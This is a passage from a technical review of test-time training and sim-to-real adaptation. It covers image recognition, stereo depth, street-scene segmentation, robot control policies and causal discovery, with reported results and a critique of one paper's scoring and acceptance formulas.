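Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, replaced rotation with a more general task. A program cuts the image into a grid of, for example, 196 patches and hides 75% of them, and the network fills in the missing pixels. This requires no notion of "up", so it also works for a frog seen from above. With f as the encoder and g as the decoder that draws the missing patches, the training step for a test image x is

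f_x, g_x = argmin over f and g of l_s(g(f(mask(x))), x),

where l_s is the mean squared difference between the reconstructed and the real pixels. Each image gets 20 gradient steps, each on a batch of 128 copies with different patches hidden, and then the weights are reset.

Gandelsman and colleagues also had to change how the model was trained before test time. They took an encoder trained only to reconstruct images, froze it, and trained a main head on its features. Fine-tuning the encoder for recognition beforehand worked badly, because reconstruction at test time destroyed the recognition features that the main head relied on.

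Average accuracy across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at their most severe rose from 32.1% to 43.3%. A static network with conventional fine-tuning averaged 34.4%. The gain was 13 points for Gaussian noise but less than one point for changes in brightness. On a century of American yearbook portraits, whose look changed naturally over time, the gain was only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

A linear model gives some idea of why it helps to start from trained weights instead of learning from the test image alone. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs and x̃ the corrupted test input, and base the prediction on the main direction of variation in

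(1 − α)Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ.

Setting α = 0 gives the static model, which is biased because its data came from the wrong distribution, while α = 1 relies entirely on one input, which is unbiased but very noisy. Gandelsman and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that some α above 0 gives a lower average error than the static model.

The networks in these experiments all learned from real photographs rather than simulated data, and in the main benchmarks a program corrupted the test photographs. The results show that training on one unlabelled image can reduce the errors caused by some kinds of corruption, but they don't measure a sim-to-real gap.

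### Adapting a depth network while driving

Stereo depth estimation starts from simulated data because a renderer provides the depth of every pixel, whereas measuring true depth on a real road takes a laser scanner and a lot of cleaning up. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the images from two side-by-side cameras, and the difference in pixels is called the disparity, d. The object's depth is f·B/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 700 and B = 0.5 metres, a disparity of 35 pixels puts a car 10 metres away, and one of 7 pixels puts it 50 metres away.

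Tonioni, Tosi and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time self-adaptive deep stereo*, trained a small network called MADNet on rendered scenes only. They then ran it on KITTI, about 43,000 pairs of frames from cameras on a real car. For each pair, the network predicts a disparity for every pixel of the left image l. A program uses these disparities to rebuild the left image from the right image r:

r̃(u, v) = r(u − d(u, v), v).

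If the disparities are correct, r̃ should look like l. The photometric loss measures how far it doesn't:

L = 0.85 · (1 − SSIM(l, r̃))/2 + 0.15 · |l − r̃|.

SSIM is a similarity score that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and equals 1 when they are identical. The second term is the difference in pixel values. This method needs no second head because the loss depends directly on the disparities the network predicts. For the same reason, minimizing this loss is a much closer substitute for the real task than predicting a rotation.

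Tonioni and colleagues record the error on each pair before they take a gradient step on it, and carry the new weights to the next pair. Each prediction therefore benefits only from earlier frames. These were their results over the whole drive, where a pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels:

| Network | Training on real images | Wrong pixels | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
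| MADNet | None | 38.84% | 39.5 |
| MADNet | Online, whole network | 2.17% | 14.3 |
| MADNet | Online, one module per frame | 3.37% | 25.4 |
| MADNet | Beforehand, with labels | 2.67% | 39.5 |
| DispNetC | None | 9.09% | 15.9 |
| DispNetC | Online, whole network | 3.45% | 5.2 |
| DispNetC | Beforehand, with labels | 4.40% | 15.9 |

For the third row, "Real-Time Self-Adaptive Deep Stereo" splits MADNet into modules that work at different resolutions. The method updates one module per frame and is more likely to choose one whose recent updates reduced the loss. This recovers much of the speed lost by updating the whole network on every frame.

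Both networks did better with online adaptation than with fine-tuning on 400 labelled real pairs. The comparison favours adaptation in one respect, because the online networks had tens of thousands of frames from the roads they were tested on. On the shortest part of the drive, with 1,149 frames, MADNet got 8.91% of pixels wrong with full adaptation and 6.77% with labelled fine-tuning. In one sequence that Tonioni and colleagues tracked, full adaptation needed about 900 frames, or a minute of driving, to match labelled fine-tuning.

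The drop from 38.84% to 2.17% is also due in large part to MADNet's poor initial transfer. DispNetC, also trained only on rendered scenes, started at 9.09%.

### Where matching pixels gives the wrong depth

Two patches can have a low photometric loss because they look alike, even if they show different points in the world. On a blank white wall, disparities of 10 and 20 pixels both match white with white, although they correspond to distances of 35 and 17.5 metres for the cameras described above. The loss is the same for both, so it provides no gradient to choose between them. A railing causes a similar problem because each bar matches several others.

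Occlusion can give the correct disparity a high loss. For example, the left camera may see a strip of road that a parked car hides from the right camera. Warping the right image with the true disparity puts part of the car in that strip, so training pushes the network towards a wrong disparity that fills it with road-coloured pixels.

Reflections can cause a wrong depth prediction to have a low loss. If a car window reflects a building, the best match between the two images gives the apparent depth of the reflected building, which is well behind the glass. The same weights process the whole image, so training on this wrong depth can also affect predictions elsewhere.

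One remedy is to train only on matches that seem reliable. *Learning to Adapt for Stereo* (2019) prepares the network for adaptation in advance and learns a measure of how far to trust the unsupervised error. Poggi, Tonioni and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Adaptation for Deep Stereo*, took labels from a traditional stereo algorithm instead. Such an algorithm follows fixed matching rules and has never trained on rendered scenes, so it behaves much the same on real and synthetic images. They match left to right and right to left, keep the pixels where the two results agree, and use the loss

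L = η · |y − z|,

where y is the network's disparity, z is the algorithm's, and η is 1 for trusted pixels and 0 for the rest. In their runs on KITTI, this reduced the error from 4.09% to 2.46% when they updated one module at a time. With updates to the whole network, the improvement was only from 2.43% to 2.28%.

The filter leaves no labels in many of the regions where the network needs to improve. *RobIA* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2025) fills these gaps with predictions from a second network, which adapts to the new scenes by changing only a small set of scaling and shifting weights. The main network can then train on the whole image, but in the filled regions its labels are again a network's predictions, which may be wrong.

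### Static stereo networks have caught up

The early stereo results are now mostly of historical interest, because static networks have become far better at generalizing from rendered to real scenes. Poggi and Tosi (2024), in *Federated Online Adaptation for Deep Stereo*, repeated the KITTI test with newer networks, all trained on rendered scenes. Without adaptation, RAFT-Stereo got 1.75% of pixels wrong, fewer than the adapted MADNet of 2018, and their redesigned MADNet 2 got 4.21% wrong, compared with 38.84% for the original MADNet.

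Adaptation still helped MADNet 2, reducing its error to 1.25% with the photometric loss and to 1.06% with labels from a traditional algorithm. With the second method, this small network was more accurate than RAFT-Stereo, a large static one, and took 18 milliseconds per frame compared with 333. Poggi and Tosi did not report results for RAFT-Stereo with adaptation, so the comparison doesn't show that the best networks need it.

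Static networks have improved further since then. *WAFT-Stereo* (2026) trained on about 7.7 million rendered pairs. On ETH3D, a benchmark of real scenes, it reduced the share of visible pixels with an error above one pixel by 81% compared with FoundationStereo, the strongest established model not trained on the target data. Its fastest version processes more than 21 frames per second. *TRUST-Stereo* (2026) also reports strong results on real benchmarks without adaptation, after training on 1.4 million rendered pairs. Rendered labels have an advantage over the photometric loss on windows and blank walls because they give the true depth there.

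Poggi and Tosi argue that adaptation can still help in conditions that training never covered, such as sensor noise at night or reflections on wet roads. This is plausible, and Ko and colleagues also focus on changing weather and lighting. But a large gain on daytime KITTI from a weak starting network is no longer good evidence for adaptation.

### Training a model towards confident predictions

Street-scene recognition and object recognition have no second camera to check against. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, found a training signal in the classifier's own output. If the classifier gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy of its prediction is

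H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes.

Tent takes gradient steps that reduce the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, which makes the classifier more confident. With two classes, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.33. Tent needs no second head or special training beforehand, so people can apply it to a network someone else trained.

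The justification for training a classifier to make more confident predictions is that these are right more often than uncertain ones, so the classifier can use its clear cases to sort out the doubtful ones. However, the loss does not depend on whether a prediction is correct. If the classifier gives a truck a 0.6 probability of being a car, a training step on that image alone makes "car" more likely. With a single image, the classifier can also minimize the loss without becoming more accurate, by putting all the probability on the class it already ranks highest.

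Tent guards against this by changing very little and by using a batch of predictions. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x to

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β.

Tent recomputes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ from the test batch and takes gradient steps only on γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the weights. Recomputing μ and σ can help by itself. For example, if game images are more colourful than photographs, some features will have a different average on real streets, and the new mean corrects for that without labels.

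These restrictions aren't always enough. When Wang and colleagues applied a classifier trained on clean handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, warns that entropy minimisation can accumulate errors as it continues.

### From game streets to real streets

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on real street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, using a network trained on images from Grand Theft Auto V to label street scenes. The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true label assign to that class by the number that either one assigns to it, and it averages these ratios over the classes. A perfect score is 100.

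The static network scored 28.8. Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised this to 31.4, and Tent raised it to 35.8. Adapting to each image separately, with ten steps and then a reset, scored 36.4. One photograph is enough because the network makes a prediction for every pixel, so a single street scene provides a large batch of predictions.

A more recent test found much less benefit. *TestMate* (Fotiou, Mygdalis and Pitas, 2026) compared several methods, each starting from the same network trained on the 25,000 game frames that Richter and colleagues labelled. The network scored 36.7 on Cityscapes without adaptation and 37.2 with Tent. It scored 37.3 with EATA, which leaves out the most uncertain pixels, and 36.8 with CoTTA, which learns from the predictions of a slowly changing copy of the network.

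The newer test used a different network that started almost eight points higher, so that network may not have made some of the mistakes that Tent fixed in 2020. Among individual classes, Tent raised the score for roads from 63.3 to 68.5, but lowered the scores for trains from 6.4 to 2.5 and for bicycles from 26.6 to 23.0. Roads cover much of a typical street image, so a loss that adds up confidence over pixels gives them more weight than a distant bicycle.

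Two methods that take no gradient steps did better. DIGA, which stores typical features of each class as it sees more test images, scored 41.3. TestMate, which scored 39.6, uses a separate model pretrained on a large and varied set of images to outline the objects in a scene, then shifts the predictions for uncertain pixels towards the most common class within each outline. Together they scored 42.2 and took 60 milliseconds per image, compared with 310 for Tent. Both methods adapt the predictions to the test image, but they aren't test-time training in the sense of updating weights.

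Training helps much more when there is time to collect many real images first. In the same comparison, DT-ST scored 52.1 after several passes over the whole unlabelled target dataset. This procedure is closer to ordinary fine-tuning without labels than to handling one input as it arrives.

Even that is well below what static networks now achieve with better pretraining. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, compares networks trained on the same game data to label street scenes, then tested on three real datasets not used in training. The best network with the older ResNet-101 design and pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of real photographs, averaged 48.0 mIoU. SoRA, which builds on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images, averaged 68.3. These averages aren't directly comparable with the Cityscapes scores above, but the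 20-point difference between the two static networks is far larger than any gain from Tent or its successors in 2026.

This result doesn't come from simulation alone, because foundation models have usually been trained on many real images before they are trained on the game. The choice of simulator also matters. The best score after training on Synthia, another synthetic street dataset, was 55.1, although that average covers 16 classes instead of 19.

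### From rendered objects to photographs

VisDA-C is the corresponding test for classifying whole images. The training images are renderings of 3D models from 12 classes, and the test images are real photographs. Wang and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet and then on the renderings, which misclassified 56.1% of the photographs. Tent reduced this to 45.6%, and updating every layer except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%.

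That last result conflicts with their experiments on corrupted photographs, where updating all the weights never beat the static network. Going from renderings to photographs is a larger change than adding noise, and rescaling features may not be enough to correct for it. Without labels, a developer cannot easily tell in advance which case applies.

The 2020 starting point is weak by current standards, but similar ones are still used. In *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the unadapted network classified only 41–43% of the VisDA-C photographs correctly in a test that also included unrelated images, such as handwritten digits.

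*COLA* (2025) starts instead from CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned pictures to match images with text. Its test-time adaptation improved on the best earlier methods by 5.9 percentage points with one version of CLIP and by 7.6 with another. This is good evidence that adaptation can still improve a strong pretrained model, but weaker evidence that it can repair a simulator's mistakes, because CLIP didn't learn what a bus or a bicycle looks like from the renderings.

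## Adapting robot policies during deployment

Whenever a robot moves, its camera records what happened and its control program records the command it sent, so collecting real observations takes no extra work. Rewards are harder to get. A simulator has the exact positions of a cube and its target, so it can score every move, but on a real table someone would have to build a measuring system to produce the same score.

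*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir et al., 2020) introduced Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), a method that keeps training a robot's policy during deployment without rewards. PAD uses the same design as the image classification work, with one encoder and two heads, but takes its training signal mainly from the robot's own movements.

### Predicting the action between two images

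In PAD, an encoder e with weights θ_e turns a camera image o_t into features, and an action head with weights θ_a turns the features into a command a_t. A second head s, with weights θ_s, receives the features of two successive images and predicts the command that led from one to the other. This task is called inverse dynamics. For continuous commands, its loss is the squared error

L(θ_s, θ_e) = ‖a_t − s(e(o_t), e(o_{t+1}))‖².

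In simulation, where rewards are available, the network learns both tasks together:

minimise over θ_a, θ_s, θ_e: J(θ_a, θ_e) + α L(θ_s, θ_e).

Here J is a reinforcement-learning loss that falls as the policy earns more reward, and α sets the weight of the second task. On the real robot only L remains. Each time step then goes as follows:

1. The camera delivers a new image, which shows the result of the last command.
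2. A program makes a batch of 32 randomly cropped copies of the latest observation.
3. One gradient step on L updates the encoder and the inverse-dynamics head.
4. The action head, whose weights stay fixed, chooses the next command from the updated encoder's features.

The new weights carry over from one step to the next until the episode ends.

Training a network f to predict the next features from the current ones and the command, with the loss ‖f(e(o_t), a_t) − e(o_{t+1})‖², allows a useless solution. If the encoder maps every image to the zero vector and f always outputs zero, the loss is exactly zero and the features contain no information. Inverse dynamics avoids this because, with constant features, the head s gets the same input whatever the robot did. Its best guess is then the average command, and the loss equals the variance of the commands. Predicting the next image pixel by pixel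 would also prevent the collapse, but Hansen and colleagues considered that far too hard.

Jeong, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Sim-to-Real Adaptation for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, kept forward prediction and changed the loss. Let ẑ_i be the predicted features of image i and z_k the actual features of image k. Their contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(−‖ẑ_i − z_i‖) / Σ_k exp(−‖ẑ_i − z_k‖) ],

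where the sum runs over all images in the batch. The loss is low only if the prediction is closer to the right image than to the others. If all N images have the same features, the loss is log N instead of zero, so collapsing no longer pays.

### Gains in simulation

PAD's updates improved results in 31 of 36 test environments, compared with keeping the same network's weights frozen. The environments were 22 simulated control tests with new colours, backgrounds or objects, four mazes with new textures or lighting, six tests on a real robot arm, and four simulated tests with changed physics.

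The table gives the total reward per episode for six of the nine control tasks with random colours, averaged over ten training runs. The domain-randomised policy trained on 100 colour schemes. The two frozen columns show the reward for PAD's network without updates.

| Task | Original colours, frozen | New colours, frozen | New colours, PAD | New colours, domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
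| Walker, walk | 911 | 406 | 468 | 594 |
| Walker, stand | 966 | 743 | 797 | 715 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 849 | 585 | 630 | 647 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 919 | 471 | 563 | 470 |
| Finger, spin | 928 | 757 | 803 | 465 |
| Cheetah, run | 384 | 121 | 159 | 145 |

PAD improved performance on all nine tasks and beat domain randomisation on six, even though the randomised policy had trained on colours from the same distribution as the test colours, but with less variation. However, PAD recovered only a small part of the lost performance. In the walking task, the new colours lowered the frozen network's score by 505 points, and PAD recovered 62 of them.

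PAD does better when it has more time to adapt. On the walking task, its advantage over the frozen network grew from 15% to 44% when episodes were ten times as long. When Hansen and colleagues reset the weights after every step, much of the benefit disappeared, and PAD scored slightly below the frozen network on the standing task. A single observation evidently contains too little information about the new environment.

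They also compared PAD with ordinary fine-tuning, which used rewards from the new environment. On the walking task, fine-tuning scored 395 after one episode of data, 489 after ten and 561 after a hundred. PAD scored 468 without any rewards, nearly as high as fine-tuning on ten episodes.

The wrong second task can harm a policy. In the mazes, where the robot chooses from a small set of moves, Hansen and colleagues used rotation prediction as the second task. When they tried inverse dynamics instead, the updates made the policy worse in all four test mazes. Even in the unchanged training maze, the score fell from 585 to −416. The count of 31 out of 36 therefore depends on the developer picking the right second task for each problem. Without rewards, a robot would have no signal that its updates were making the policy worse.

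### Reaching and pushing with a real arm

Hansen and colleagues then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Kinova Gen3 arm with an uncalibrated camera. The arm had to reach a red disc in one task and push a yellow cube to the disc in the other. They tested the policies with a plain table, a patterned tablecloth and moving disco lights. Each success rate below comes from 25 runs.

| Test | Frozen, no second head | Domain randomisation | Frozen, with second head | PAD |
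|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, plain table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, tablecloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Push, plain table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Push, tablecloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Push, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

Each run counts for four percentage points, so the gain from updating under disco lights in the reaching task is one extra success. The result for pushing on the tablecloth is more convincing because successes rose from 16 to 22.

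Most of these tests concern the scene's appearance, the gap that updating an image encoder is best suited to close. But the tablecloth also greatly increased friction, so appearance may not explain the whole gain. In simulation, Hansen and colleagues changed the cube's mass, size and friction, the position of the arm's mount and the speed of the gripper. PAD raised the success rate from 48% to 76% when they made all of these changes together, but it made almost no difference when they moved only the mount.

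PAD may still not handle friction, contact or delay in general. If the cloth halves the distance that the cube moves for a given command, the inverse-dynamics head, trained in simulation, infers a command half as large as the real one. The gradient step corrects this error by changing the features, but the loss doesn't require the action head to push harder. A delay is worse, because the loss then pairs each movement with the wrong command. The camera also can't reveal the cube's weight before the arm touches the cube. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mass, friction and contact, and notes that a small push can provide the missing information.

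### Correcting the commands

*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) uses inverse dynamics to correct the commands directly. It leaves the policy frozen, on the grounds that the planned movement is usually still right when an arm has weakened or a load is heavier than it looks. An inverse-dynamics model trained on the unchanged robot takes the actual movement as input and computes ν, the command that would have caused it on the unchanged robot. If the control program sent x = 4 and the model computes ν = 2, the arm is responding at half strength, and the program should send 8 to get the planned movement.

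Noise could also produce a low ν, so RoboAda compares three explanations for each direction of movement. Either nothing has changed, or the robot scales and shifts every command, or its response depends on its state, as when a load appears only after a grasp. RoboAda gives more weight to explanations that correctly predict new movements, and it keeps the correction small while the evidence is unclear. Its estimate of how strongly the arm responds settled at the true value within four to six short sequences of actions.

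RoboAda raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9% across five pretrained policies and eleven physical changes. On one of these policies, Zhang and colleagues also tested seven other adaptation methods, several of which update weights by gradient steps. The best of them reached 52.3%, compared with 69.6% for RoboAda and 33.0% for the frozen policy. All seven also failed a test for doing no harm, because they lost more than five percentage points when nothing had changed. The experiments show that RoboAda can correct for physical changes imposed in a simulator, but not yet that it works on a real arm that is worn or overloaded.

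### Practising in a learned world model

The policies in RoboAda are recent and large, and several are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun et al., 2026) adapted such a policy with a world model, a network that predicts the video frames that would follow from a robot's actions. The experiment shows what a robot can gain by practising in an artificial copy of the scene in front of it, but it doesn't test a simulator-trained policy, because both the policy and the world model had learned from real robot data.

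Training needs one photograph of the scene and an instruction such as "close the drawer". The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the resulting frames, and after at most 40 steps GPT-4o judges from the frames whether the robot did the job. The reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy makes a group of eight attempts, and each attempt k gets the score

A_k = (r_k − μ)/σ,

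where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, and the training procedure drops the group.

In 50 trials on a real robot, this practice raised the success rate for closing a drawer from 62% to 100%, without using any new real attempts for training. Performance on other tasks generally got worse, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Broader practice in the same world model, on tasks outside the real-robot test, left drawer closing at 62% but raised success at putting a toy eggplant in a sink from 4% to 72%. An operator could protect the other skills by discarding the specialised weights after the job, but would then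 need a new training run for each job. Sharma and colleagues' standard runs took one to two days on four data-centre graphics processors, so this kind of training suits a robot that will repeat a task many times.

The policy can also learn to exploit mistakes in the world model or the judge. Real experience can correct the world model. After the world model was trained on about 100 real attempts at each of four tasks, a policy trained with it closed the drawer in 95% of trials.

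*Juno* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of failed attempts. It updates the world model on all attempts, because even a failed one shows accurately what the robot's actions did, and then fine-tunes the policy only on the successful ones. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark for policies trained on real data, this raised average success from 68.5% to 72.7%. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a proposed update to the working policy only after later observations support it. This gained 3.2 points over ordinary test-time training on one robot in SimplerEnv, but the benefit depended on the task and the robot. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress towards the goal at each step and uses the estimate as a reward. *TTT-VLA* (2026) instead adapts a latent prompt, an additional learned input to the policy.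 The gains reported for *Juno* and *VANE* are small compared with the drawer result, but they are averages over several tasks.

Training a world model during a task can help even when the test conditions resemble those in training. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) tested agents in simulated mazes with a new layout in every episode. Each agent kept training its world model and policy on what it saw and the rewards it received, with half of every batch taken from old training data to prevent overfitting. In the largest two-dimensional maze, the best agent's score rose from 172 to 244, compared with 201 for a human player. The layouts came from the same generator as in training, so the result supports Sun's second intuition, that a model can gain from specialising in one case even without distribution shift.

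### Estimating the conditions with fixed weights

A robot can also adapt without changing any weights. *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), combines a base policy π with an adaptation module φ. The module turns the robot's recent history into a short list of numbers z_t, which summarises conditions such as the terrain or a load, and the policy uses this summary to choose its command:

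z_t = φ(recent observations and commands), a_t = π(o_t, z_t).

RMA applies amortised inference to physics. Both of its networks learn in simulation, where the true conditions are available. Peng's puck-pushing policy did something similar with its memory, but RMA uses a separate component to estimate the conditions.

RMA needs no real training data. Kumar and colleagues put the simulator-trained networks directly on a four-legged A1 robot, which walked over rocks, slippery ground, tall vegetation and stairs. To adapt as the robot walks, the module needs only a record of its recent movements. This makes RMA much less demanding than PAD for handling hidden physical conditions, provided the simulator varied those conditions during training. In the RoboAda experiments, a method in the style of RMA raised success from 33.0% to 44.8%. It ranked in the middle of the seven methods compared with RoboAda,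 which reached 69.6%.

*VLRLA* (2026) also keeps the weights fixed, but gives a vision-language-action model a record of its past attempts and their rewards. The model can therefore learn from one attempt to the next, though this requires a reward on the real robot.

### Retuning the simulator

If the simulator's settings are wrong, real trials can help to correct them. The usual approach is system identification, which looks for settings c that make simulated movements τ_sim resemble real ones:

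minimise over c: distance(τ_sim(c), τ_real).

SimOpt (2018) uses recorded real trajectories to adjust a whole distribution of simulator settings, then retrains the policy in the revised simulator. It does not require real rewards.

Matching works well when the simulator can reproduce reality. *AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai et al., 2023) shows how it can fail when the simulator is misspecified. In the simulator, a bottle's weight had no effect on how far it slid after a push, but two real bottles of the same shape and different weights consistently travelled different distances, so no simulator setting could reproduce both. System identification chose too little friction, and the resulting policy pushed the bottle too gently.

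AdaptSim chooses settings by how well the resulting policy performs in reality. With ρ as the distribution of settings, its objective is

maximise over ρ: R_real(π_ρ), where π_ρ is the best policy for simulators drawn from ρ.

Searching for ρ by trial and error on a real robot would take too long, so Ren and colleagues first practice the search in simulation. They pick simulated environments to stand in for the real one and train a second network to adjust the settings based on how the current policy performs. On the real robot, this network uses the results of a few trials to raise or lower each setting by a fixed step, or leave it unchanged. The policy then trains again in simulation, and the cycle repeats.

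When pushing a heavy bottle, AdaptSim reached a normalised reward of about 0.83 after 16 real pushes. Training directly on real pushes and fine-tuning a domain-randomised policy each took 40. AdaptSim also found simulator settings that were less realistic but produced better policies. For scooping up a slice of cucumber with a spatula, system identification correctly modelled the slice as a cylinder, but the resulting policy failed every time. AdaptSim modelled it as an ellipsoid, and its policy succeeded in 60% of trials. In a simulated pendulum test, AdaptSim's settings reproduced the target's movements less accurately than system identification did (an error of 17.6 against 12.1) but earned a higher reward (0.96 against 0.76).

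The method requires somebody to measure the outcome of every real trial, and the policy has to train again after each change of settings. It also did no better than the other methods at scooping up Brussels sprouts, which behaved too differently from anything in the simulation.

### Training on simulated and real data together

Developers with some real data can mix it into the simulator training. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, collected 20 to 50 successful demonstrations per task by guiding a real arm by remote control, and generated 1,000 more in simulation. They first trained a policy to imitate both sets. Then the policy practised in simulation with rewards while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations:

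L_total = L_RL(simulation) + β L_imitation(real demonstrations).

OpenVLA, one of the two policies tested, had an average success rate on four real tasks of 9% after training on the real demonstrations alone, 40% with the simulated demonstrations added, and 64% after the simulated practice. For the other policy, π0.5, the figures were 27%, 46% and 66%. The tests used one trained copy of each policy, and each drawer task had only 20 trials, but the overall gains are large. The method needs real demonstrations, without which π0.5 succeeded in only 6.3% of pick-and-place trials, compared with 81.3% for the full method. All this training happens before deployment, so the robot's weights stay fixed while it works.

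Jeong and colleagues adapted a policy without real demonstrations or rewards. They trained it to stack cubes in simulation with domain randomisation, then ran it on a real arm to collect five hours of unlabelled data. They retrained only the first layer of the encoder, using a contrastive loss on real and simulated images and the original stacking objective in simulation. The adapted policy succeeded in 62% of 50 real attempts, compared with 46% for domain randomisation alone.

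When Jeong and colleagues dropped the stacking objective during this second stage, the success rate fell to 12%. PAD also drops its main objective on the real robot, yet it stayed stable even in the long episodes. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this is because PAD's encoder learns both tasks together from the start, so the later updates continue its training on one of them. Jeong's encoder was first trained on the contrastive task after it had learned to stack, and adapting to that task alone made the network forget stacking.

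## Building labelled training data from the test dataset

Test-time training methods for images and robots use a substitute task because photographs and camera streams come without labels for the main task. In causal discovery, a network can train on the main task itself, because each test instance is a whole table of measurements from which a program can generate labelled data. The program can fit a causal model to the table under any guessed graph, then simulate new tables from the fitted model. The correct graph for each new table is known because the program chose it before generating the data.

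Deng and colleagues developed this idea into TTT-SCL (test-time training for supervised causal learning). In TTT-SCL, a program configures a simulator for each test table, replacing the one that a person configured in advance. Chen and colleagues, who built a related method for experimental data, name ML4S (2022) as the closest earlier work. ML4S also generated training graphs near the test case, but it learned only which variables are linked.

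### From one table to 200

For a test table with n rows and d variables, TTT-SCL works as follows:

1. A conventional algorithm makes a first guess at the graph, the seed graph. The main version uses NOTEARS, which looks for the linear equations with the smallest squared error while ruling out causal loops. The seed can also be random.
2. The program proposes a small change to the current graph. It adds, deletes or reverses one arrow, provided this creates no loop.
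3. It scores the old and new graphs on the test table. A random draw, weighted by the scores, decides whether to keep the change.
4. It makes 2,000 proposals in this way and saves the current graph after each of the last 200.
5. Under each saved graph, it fits an equation and a noise distribution for every variable to the test table, then generates a new table of n rows.
6. A network with AVICI's design trains on the 200 pairs of table and graph, and then predicts the graph of the original table.

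In the fifth step, let pa(i) be the supposed causes of variable i in a saved graph. The program fits a function f̂_i that predicts x_i from those causes. The errors of this prediction,

ε̂_i = x_i − f̂_i(x_pa(i)),

provide the noise distribution. To generate a new row, the program starts with the variables that have no causes and follows the arrows, drawing fresh noise each time:

x̃_i = f̂_i(x̃_pa(i)) + ε̃_i.

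Each f̂_i is a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per cause. The simulated tables therefore take their curve shapes and noise from the real table. This targets the unfamiliar equations and noise that hurt AVICI.

A wrong guess at the real graph still gives a correctly labelled training example, which can be useful. Suppose X affects Z both directly and through Y, but half of the saved graphs omit the direct arrow. Tables generated from those graphs show no association between X and Z beyond what Y explains, while tables from the other half do. The network can learn to recognise this extra association and check the real table for it, whereas a vote among the saved graphs would end in a tie.

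### Fit minus the number of arrows

The score rewards graphs that make the observed values likely and charges one point per arrow:

score(G) = AD(G) − number of arrows in G.

AD stands for "alignment of distribution", and Deng and colleagues define it as an average log-probability:

AD(G) = (1/d) Σ_i (1/n) Σ_t log p(x_i in row t | f_i applied to the causes of i in row t).

The charge for arrows is necessary because an extra cause almost always improves the fit a little, even when it has no real effect.

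Taken literally, this formula would nearly always give the best score to a graph with no arrows, because the penalty for adding an arrow would outweigh the improvement in fit. Suppose the noise is normal, and an arrow reduces the unexplained variance of one of ten variables from 1 to v. AD then rises by (1/10) × ½ ln(1/v). To outweigh the penalty of 1, ln(1/v) would have to exceed 20, which means leaving less than about two billionths of the variance unexplained.

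The reported values of AD don't match the formula either. They are −363 for random smooth curves, −220.5 for linear equations and −308 for polynomials. The average log-probability of a normal variable with variance 1 is about −1.4, so −363 can't be an average per variable and row. Dividing by 200, the number of rows in the simulated tables, gives −1.8, −1.1 and −1.5, which are reasonable. The program probably summed the log-probabilities over the rows and averaged only over the variables. In that case, the arrow in the example raises AD by 10 ln(1/v) and is worth including once it explains about 10% of the variance.

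Deng and colleagues compare their score to the Akaike information criterion, which subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each fitted parameter. Because AD averages over variables, the penalty for each arrow in their score is actually d units when there are d variables. With ten variables, this is a reasonable penalty for a curve with ten coefficients. With 30 variables, the penalty for the same curve would be three times as large, for no obvious reason.

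### Accepting and rejecting changes

The printed rule for the third step accepts a new graph with probability

α = min(1, score(new) / score(current)).

All the reported average scores are negative, but this rule makes sense only for positive scores. As printed, it accepts almost everything and slightly favours worse graphs. If the score falls from −400 to −410, the ratio is 1.025 and the program always accepts the change. If the score rises from −400 to −390, the ratio is 0.975 and the program rejects the improvement 2.5% of the time.

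The program probably used a different rule from the printed one. Under the printed rule, the penalty for arrows would have pushed the search very slightly towards more arrows. But when Deng and colleagues included the penalty, the saved graphs had between 3 and 12 fewer arrows on average than without it.

Similar searches normally use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) gives as

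α = min(1, [π(new) Q(current | new)] / [π(current) Q(new | current)]).

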